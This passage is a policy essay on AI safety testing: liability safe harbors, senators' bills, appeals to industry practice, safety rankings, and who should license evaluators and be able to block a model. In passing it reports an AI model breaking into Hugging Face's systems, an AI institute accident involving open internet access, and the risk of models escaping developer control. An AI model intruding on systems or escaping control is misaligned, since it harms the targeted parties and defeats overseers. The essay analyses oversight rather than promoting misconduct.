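These laws show that a safe harbor's standard can be updated, but updates help only if someone improves it. Developers would choose their certifiers and presumably pay them, so competition could favor certifiers that offer cheaper audits over those that develop more revealing tests. NIST doesn't rely on income from the companies it advises, but its AI framework mostly describes how to manage risks and doesn't specify which results are good enough.

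A legislature could reduce the danger by limiting the protection to risks that the certifier tested for, and by ending it when the developer learns of a serious risk that the tests missed. A company certified for biological risks would then have no protection in a case about a computer worm. Some developers would find this narrower protection not worth the cost of certification. That may be acceptable while testing is immature, because those developers would remain subject to ordinary negligence law.

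### Opposite bargains in the Senate

Senators have proposed opposing liability rules for AI. One proposal, the RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers whose AI products are used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over the product's errors if it published a model card (similar to a system card) and the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

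The RISE Act would offer a safe harbor in exchange for disclosure. A developer would not have to test as well as its rivals or obtain a certificate, as long as it was open about what it had done. The Act's supporters can argue that a professional who knows a product's limits is in the best position to prevent mistakes. That argument is reasonable if the documents describe the limits clearly, but less so if the developer never ran the test that would have revealed them.

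Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Developers would have to defend their designs rather than rely on a certificate or a published document.

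A hospital's AI system might miss a tumor because its developer tested it on too few scans of younger women. Under the RISE Act, if the developer had published the required documents and had not been reckless, the patient could sue her doctor but not the developer. She would recover nothing if the doctor had used the system competently. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could also sue the developer, which would probably offer evidence that its competitors tested on similar scans.

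## What an appeal to common practice proves in public debate

Most disputes about AI testing never reach a court or a legislature. Developers, critics and officials argue on social media, in open letters and in company documents, where nobody rules on which comparisons are relevant. Someone who points out that other companies run or skip a test may be making any of four arguments, which support different conclusions.

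### Five appeals to what others do

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any account of its safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected that AI companies customarily publish system cards, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as examples, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and wrote that it "breaks with industry best practices followed by other major AI labs" (Fortune, July 17, 2025). Both men worked for xAI's competitors, though Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with their safety evaluations.

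PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 British parliamentarians who complained to Google DeepMind on August 29, 2025, about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had promised to be open about its testing, including any government involvement. It released the model on March 25 with no safety report, published a short model card a month later, and would not tell journalists whether the UK's AISI had been involved in the testing. The parliamentarians wrote that Google had helped establish these standards, and that others would not take the standards seriously if industry leaders treated them as optional.

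By the end of 2025, xAI itself was appealing to common practice. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated December 31, the company says it draws on "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum", an association of AI developers, and on NIST and ISO documents.

Anthropic cited its competitors' conduct to explain why it would promise less. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

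The plainest "this is standard practice" came from a government body, AISI, whose report on its July 2026 accident called open internet access common.

The accusations against xAI also depend on which companies count as "major". The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

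### Four arguments and a missing test

Suppose the models of all five invented companies refuse dangerous requests in English but often answer them in Swahili. Any of the companies could discover this by translating its tests, which would cost $20,000, but none of them does. When a critic complains, one developer replies that nobody in the industry tests in Swahili. It might mean any of the following:

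| Argument | Premises about the facts | Premise about what ought to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Developers all skip the test, and they skip it because they have learned that it isn't worth the cost | Developers need only run tests that are worth the cost |
| Fairness | Every developer skips the test | Critics ought to treat like cases alike |
| Reliance | People made plans because of the existing practice, and had good reason to | Nobody ought to upset such plans without warning or a good reason |
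| Futility | The test would achieve nothing unless rivals ran it too | Nobody has to pay for a precaution that achieves nothing |

The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers slip from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The last column states that step, which people in these disputes usually leave out. Its four premises are all plausible. The problems are mostly in the middle column, or in a conclusion that goes further than the premises allow.

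The evidence argument depends on how much thought went into the practice. Say that a company that studies the Swahili test judges its value correctly 70 percent of the time, and that an outsider begins with no view either way. If all five companies study the test independently and reject it, the probability that they are right is

0.7^5 / (0.7^5 + 0.3^5) ≈ 0.99

or about 99 percent. If one company studies it and the other four copy the answer, the probability is still 70 percent. If nobody has studied it, their agreement tells the outsider nothing, and she stays at 50 percent. The developer's reply is the same in all three cases, so a critic should ask who considered the test and why they rejected it.

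In public debate, as in court, an appeal to common practice works better for an accuser than for a defender. Several companies were already publishing system cards, which was good evidence that xAI could publish one too, but much weaker evidence of how good the tests described in it had to be. xAI later published a framework and its first model card, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that they would do little to reduce risk. To guard against misalignment, xAI required only that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that this critic says has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and capabilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Public comparison with its rivals may have helped persuade xAI to publish this card, although by then California law also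 required large developers to publish such information.

An appeal to fairness proves less than a developer usually wants. A newspaper that attacks only one of the five companies for skipping the Swahili test treats it unfairly, but the newspaper could correct that by attacking all five. To show that skipping the test was acceptable, the developer would also need to show that whatever everyone does is permissible, a premise that would have excused every tug company that left its radios to the crew.

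Critics may single out one company if they have a reason for the choice. In 2025, a defender of Google could have called criticism of the company unfair because xAI and Meta published less about their tests than Google did. But British parliamentarians could reasonably start with Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. They also relied on Google's promise, which bound Google regardless of what xAI did.

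### Promises and expectations

The reliance argument barely helps the developer in the Swahili case, because nobody can have relied on a test that no company ran. The developer might say that it planned its release dates assuming English tests were enough. That is a decent reason to give it a few weeks to add the Swahili test, but not to excuse it from adding one. Reliance may even count against the developer, since people in Kenya who use the model may have assumed that someone had checked it in a language they speak.

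Reliance is more persuasive when a company abandons a precaution it used to take. How persuasive depends on what the company led people to expect, which is disputed in Anthropic's case. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its author's personal views, points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

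The warning weakens the complaint of anyone who read the policy carefully. It does not remove the complaint entirely, because a company that gains trust because its policy seems firm has some duty to correct that impression. Anthropic did openly announce and explain the change, so people could at least stop relying on the old policy.

Critics can also hold a company to its own rules without mentioning its competitors. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, in breach of California's SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes OpenAI as "confident" that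 it complied. OpenAI had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the new document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI could not answer this charge by showing that Google and Meta don't assign such tiers either, because neither promised to.

### When acting alone is pointless

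The futility argument is the most serious of the four because it is sometimes true. If only one developer fixes its model, a determined criminal who wants help in Swahili will try the other four models until one answers.

But some criminals will give up after one attempt. Suppose half of them do, and that they choose among the five models at random. One developer's fix then stops

½ × ⅕ = 10 percent

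of the misuse. If the misuse causes $10 million of harm a year, the fix prevents $1 million of it, so a $20,000 test would be well worth running even if the fix itself cost several hundred thousand dollars. The developer could also tell its rivals about the flaw, at almost no cost.

Pausing the development of a new model is different because a pause is expensive and rivals may use the time to get ahead. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could be worse than futile and leave the world less safe, though it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen."

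Anthropic's own experience gives mixed support to the argument. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it was able to introduce safeguards on its own, and at reasonable cost, against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. Those companies may have had other reasons, but on Anthropic's account acting alone did achieve something. However, Anthropic also cites a report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting models from theft by the most capable governments. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. A developer can't be at fault for failing to provide such security by itself, but it can still be at fault for building a model that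 needs it.

Outsiders can check a company's claim that restraint would be futile only if the company shows its reasoning. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. Under its current policy, if it relies on this argument while industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements are useful because they make it harder for an executive to justify a decision just by mentioning the competition. However, Anthropic still makes the comparison itself, often with little information about what its rivals are doing.

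### Blame and obligation

A developer can be obliged to run a test and still deserve only mild criticism for missing it. The obligation depends on what the test would cost and what harm it could prevent, while the blame also depends on how easy the mistake was to make. Engineers learn much of their job from colleagues and from other companies' publications, so if everyone in the field overlooked the Swahili problem, a company that overlooked it too has a partial excuse.

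The excuse is weaker for a company that has Swahili speakers on its safety staff, and it disappears once somebody publishes the flaw. All five companies then know about it, and each has to run the test even if the other four still don't. A company that ignores the published warning is just as careless if the other four ignore it too.

AISI handled its own case fairly well in this respect. Common practice helps explain why its staff had allowed open internet access, but AISI tightened its rules rather than treating that practice as a reason to continue.

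The same distinction applies to accusers. xAI could have answered Marks by saying that Anthropic's testing has faults too. If true, that might make Marks a poor person to make the criticism, but xAI would have just as much reason to test Grok 4 and publish the results.

### Coming first and being good enough

Ratings that rank companies against each other can turn common practice into a standard without anyone arguing that it should be one. Suppose auditors plant 20 dangerous flaws in each company's model, and experts have decided in advance that a release is safe only if the developer can find at least 19.

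| Company | Flaws found in the first year | Flaws found in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 3 |

Company A ranks first in both years but fails in both. Its testing is half as good in the second year, but its rank stays the same because every other company's testing gets worse by the same proportion. Ranking can also be unfair to the company at the bottom. If four companies found all 20 flaws and the fifth found 19, the fifth would rank last even though its testing was adequate.

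The AI Safety Index avoids part of this problem. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against "absolute performance standards" and ranks the companies by those grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. On "existential safety", which includes whether a company has a credible strategy for keeping advanced AI under control, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a D+. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. Either of the top two could truthfully advertise that no competitor had beaten it on existential safety, and a reader who saw only the ranking would not know that the reviewers considered its efforts very poor.

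Changes in rank are just as easy to misread. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, while its grade improved only from D to D+. In the Future of Life Institute's published scores, every company now below Meta has less than 0.9 points. A D is worth 1.0, so Meta would have reached fourth place without improving.

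## Who can legitimately define acceptable safety testing

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can grade developers against an absolute standard, but they work for a private charity, and a developer that fails loses only some reputation. If a test result is to decide whether a company may release a model, someone with more authority has to set the pass mark. In the fall of 2026, developers, safety advocates and the White House were arguing about who that should be.

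### Describing a test and accepting a risk

A biologist who has run the unlocked test many times can speak with authority about how to run it well and what it is likely to miss. That expertise does not give her the authority to decide how much danger the public must live with, because that decision imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

Suppose a biologist estimates that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year, but also speeds up medical research enough to save 150 lives a year. One person may favor release because 150 is more than 100. Another may oppose it because an epidemic would do harm beyond the deaths it caused, or because the people it killed would not be the ones the research saved. They agree on the facts, so more biological research would not resolve their disagreement.

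The two kinds of authority are harder to separate in practice. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Setting a pass mark requires the same kind of judgment. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are too dangerous to release. With a strict mark, the unlocked test stops nine of them but also holds back 18 safe models. With a lenient mark, it stops six and holds back three. The strict mark therefore delays five more safe models for each additional dangerous release it prevents. A committee that writes one of these marks into a specification has decided whether those delays are justified, even if its members think they are only describing a test.

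### Five criteria

The people who define acceptable testing must be competent, or they will require tests that look rigorous but measure little. They should be independent of the companies they judge, because anyone who profits from a release will be tempted to read a doubtful result as a pass. They should be accountable, so that someone can overrule or replace them when they get it wrong. People exposed to the risk should have a say, since they usually can't protect themselves by contract, as Hugging Face could not. The rules must also be easy to revise, because a judgment about last year's models may be wrong for this year's, as AISI found with internet access.

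A body can be well suited to describing safety tests but badly suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, or the reverse. Describing tests depends most on competence, independence and the ability to revise, while deciding on acceptable risk depends most on accountability and giving the people affected a say.

Evaluators' competence and independence often conflict. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) imagines outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic. He keeps seeing the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he thinks the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors.

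Karpf may be too pessimistic, since plenty of lawyers take a large pay cut to work as public defenders. But a country that needed several hundred evaluators could not count on finding that many people willing to make the same sacrifice. It could bar evaluators from working for a developer for some years after they leave, which would make them more independent but deter some of the most capable applicants.

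### The industry's own bodies

| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Its members | None |
| European AI standards committee | Experts draft; national standards bodies vote | Mostly the experts' employers | None, but following its standards can earn a presumption of conformity |
| METR | Its own staff | Donors | None |
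| CAISI | Federal officials | American taxpayers | None under its voluntary agreements |
| AISI | British officials | British taxpayers | None |
| Courts | Judges and juries | Taxpayers and the parties | Damages and court orders |
| Legislatures | Elected members | Taxpayers, though campaigns rely on donors | Can pass binding rules |

Developers know the most about testing and have the most to gain from a lenient standard. For now they also decide how much risk is acceptable, since each company usually releases a model when its own managers are satisfied. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks developers should have this responsibility. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September he suggested fears of AI were overblown and becoming "a panic". Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies Sacks would trust, disagrees. Stanton (2026),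 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his view that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum gives competitors a place to compare methods. Ball notes that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so they need an intermediary. The forum is a reasonable place to find out how developers run a test. But nobody on it represents the people a bad release would hurt, so its members' agreement that a risk is acceptable gives no one else a reason to accept it.

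Standards bodies admit a wider range of people, but companies still dominate. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of the 143 members of the European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies, and about 9 percent from civil society. Companies can't just outvote everyone else, because the committee works by consensus and national standards bodies vote on the result. But they can pay several employees to attend meetings and draft text for years, which few charities can afford.

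That imbalance does little harm when the committee is deciding how to record test results, but it matters much more when the committee is deciding how many qualified women a hiring program may wrongly reject. European law leaves some questions of that kind to harmonised standards. For a long time, people generally had to buy these standards to read them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that such standards form part of EU law and that the public's interest in seeing them overrides the standards bodies' copyright. Public access makes it easier to hold the committees accountable.

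### Evaluators and government institutes

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits they provided. It therefore depends less on developers' money than a commercial evaluator would, but it needs their permission to test their models just as much. A critic quoted by Karpf objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Anthropic's reported decision to leave AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 shows how easily a developer can withhold access.

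Anthropic now gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's and is in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an interesting choice because it has been the victim of a break-in by an AI model. But it is not a complete outsider, since Google and Amazon have invested in it.

Government institutes don't need developers' money. AISI began with £100 million of public funds, and both it and CAISI can work with classified information that private evaluators may never see. But neither can force a developer to hand over a model. They also answer to politicians, which makes them accountable but also means their mission can change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title, and gave it a mission that put more emphasis on American competitiveness.

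In June, OpenAI proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring how far AI can improve itself (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). CAISI is a sensible place to develop tests, provided that a change of administration does not change what counts as a dangerous result.

### Courts and legislatures

Judges are more independent of developers than any evaluator who needs the developers' cooperation. An injured person can sue without having a seat on a standards committee, and jurors come from the public that bears the risk. But judges and jurors have little technical knowledge, and they hear about a test only after someone has been hurt.

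Sacks nonetheless wants courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, rather than a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). This plan is attractive because nobody has to forecast which tests will matter. Each developer chooses its own tests and pays damages if its product does harm. But like tort law in general, the plan deals poorly with the largest catastrophes and with dangers that developers would rather not discover, which is one reason Ramakrishnan wants neutral experts to investigate before anyone is hurt.

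A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk the public must accept, because voters can remove its members and anyone exposed to the risk can lobby them. That claim is weaker if companies pay for the members' campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes Anthropic's donation to Public First, a group backing candidates who want safety rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Money from people invested in the industry may therefore have helped elect a member of Congress who votes for or against an AI bill.

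Congress is also slow. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Gold's sources saw only one AI safety bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, with a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

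A legislature can leave details such as how to run the unlocked test to experts, but it needs to decide who will choose the test, who will run it, and who can stop a release when a model fails. Two proposals that Anthropic published six weeks apart differ on these questions.

### The October bill

In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework of duties for frontier developers, including testing for catastrophic risks and disclosing the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes one of the duties as hiring at least one "qualified independent evaluator". The company then drafted a bill based on these ideas and circulated it in Congress. *Politico* published the confidential text on October 16.

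*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. No other agency could suspend a model. To block one, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

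Anthropic's draft bill sets no standards for evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, so "qualified" in Anthropic's summary would mean little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

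Fixing the fee in advance would not prevent this. Suppose an evaluator makes $2 million a year from a developer and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing the contract if it fails the developer's next model. Failing the model then costs the evaluator an expected $1 million a year, even though the developer pays for the report in full. An evaluator with many clients might still report unfavorable results to protect its reputation, but no evaluator will have many clients if only five companies train frontier models.

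Safety advocates object even more strongly to the part about courts. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, so those with the least technical knowledge would have the final say in a technical dispute. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

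Calvin makes a good point, but the omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge would already have the department's evidence of danger. The requirement that a risk be imminent is a bigger obstacle.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident within a year. The expected loss is $2 billion, twice the draft's threshold, but a judge could reasonably hold that such an unlikely accident is not imminent.

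Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That might rule out the kind of order Public Citizen has since asked a San Francisco court to issue. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules, which would make them harder to revise than those in any state law the draft would replace.

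Anthropic's best argument is that a government can abuse the power to block a model. The administration had already made the company suspend access to one of its models. An official who can do that without showing anyone the evidence could also do it to punish a company for criticizing the president. A judge with life tenure is a real protection against that. Hashim, who dislikes the draft, agrees that Anthropic wrote it as the target of a capricious executive branch. He also thinks the draft handles developers' security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

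Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as the June framework put into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. The draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal, but considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a template. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

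### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published an essay that moves a long way toward the critics. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton reports in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
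- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast the industry as a whole advances.

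Amodei's suggested speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days.

The second principle answers Bullock's objection, because evaluators would need a license. It also gives the decision about acceptable risk to the government, through what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process", whereas the October draft gave it to a judge. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. But unlike the October draft, these principles are not legislative text, and Congress will need to know who grants the licenses, what an applicant must prove, and how much risk is "unacceptable".

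Amodei opposes a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. His best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones fail if a single company ignores them. By his account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that spends three months on extra testing may lose its lead. If the law makes all of them wait, each is less likely to fall behind by being cautious.

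Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei would require by law. This gap is consistent with his argument that a company can't go much further alone, but also with a company not wanting to go further.

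*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

### Two charges of capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies end up steering the regulator that is supposed to control them. He made a more specific argument in an October post about the draft bill, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it treats any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. That threshold is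 a tenth of the one in California's SB 53.

This is a serious objection. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a startup with $100 million. The large company could sincerely support the rule and also be glad if it put a competitor out of business.

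But the objection is to the threshold, and legislators can change it or add one based on revenue, as California did, without giving up on testing. Ball, who also worries about fixed thresholds, would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. Neither change would satisfy Sacks if he thinks the government should not approve models at all, but then he objects to regulation in general, not to who wrote it.

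Critics on the left also fear capture but want the opposite remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf argues that Amodei is asking the government to impose Anthropic's existing tests and audits on everyone. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines.

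Karpf wrote in September about a voluntary scheme. The November version would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which addresses his point about banks, but it does not specify who would pay them.

One way to examine the charge is to look at how each proposal would affect Anthropic. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would mainly burden its rivals. The waiting period would delay it 46 to 76 days longer than its own policy does, and would burden whichever company had the strongest model. The power to block training could stop Anthropic's largest projects. Those two proposals look like poor choices for a company that only wanted an advantage. The fifth, a limit on the whole industry's pace, is harder to judge because it could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock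 market debut, so the company's shareholders now have a direct interest in how long any delay lasts.

In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. The suspicion is healthy, given how drug companies have shaped the medical customs that protect doctors who prescribe their products, but it does not show that a particular rule is bad. Legislators can take a developer's advice about how to run a test without taking its advice about who should be allowed to fail it.

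### Dividing the work

No single body meets all five criteria, which is the main argument for dividing the job among several. A legislature could decide which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. A government institute could choose the tests, update them and license evaluators. The evaluators could run the tests and be paid from a common fund that all developers contribute to, so that no developer could punish a bad report. Developers would provide access and suggest better methods. Courts would compensate victims and stop officials from abusing their powers.

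Britain did something like the first two steps for nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into a proposed power station at Sizewell, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish its view of tolerable risk for public discussion. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, did so in 1988. It suggested that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. It later revised the document in response to comments. Engineers still designed the tests, but the public could see and dispute the risk limit they were working to.

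Nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often pumps and valves failed. No existing test of an AI model gives a comparable probability. If Congress limited the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000, the institute would have to guess what pass mark would meet that limit, and its scientists would in effect be deciding how much risk to accept. They could return part of that decision to an elected official by publishing which dangers they expect each possible pass mark to miss and how many safe models they expect it to hold back, then letting the official choose.

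Several bodies also provide less protection than their number suggests if they rely on the same information. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a government institute each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If they work independently, all three miss the same one only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent of the time. If the evaluator and the institute both rely on the developer's account of its tests, the figure could be close to 20 percent. Divided responsibility can even make people less careful, as the open internet connection at Irregular suggests.

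The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the duties listed in OpenAI's June proposal form a sequence, in which some steps depend on others that the company did not spell out. A developer can't hire a licensed evaluator until somebody issues licenses, and nobody can sensibly issue them without some agreement on what a competent evaluation looks like. If Congress waits for that agreement, developers will keep judging their own models in the meantime, but if it doesn't wait, the first licenses will probably go to the few evaluators that developers already know.

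The power to stop a release is the hardest to assign. Safety advocates worry that a court would act too late, while Anthropic's concern is that an official could block a release out of spite. Congress could let an agency block a model for 30 days on its own authority, then require it to convince a court to extend the block. A malicious official could still do considerable damage to a developer in 30 days, since rivals are only months behind. A dangerous model could do more damage in that time, but the agency would have to identify it using tests that are still being developed.
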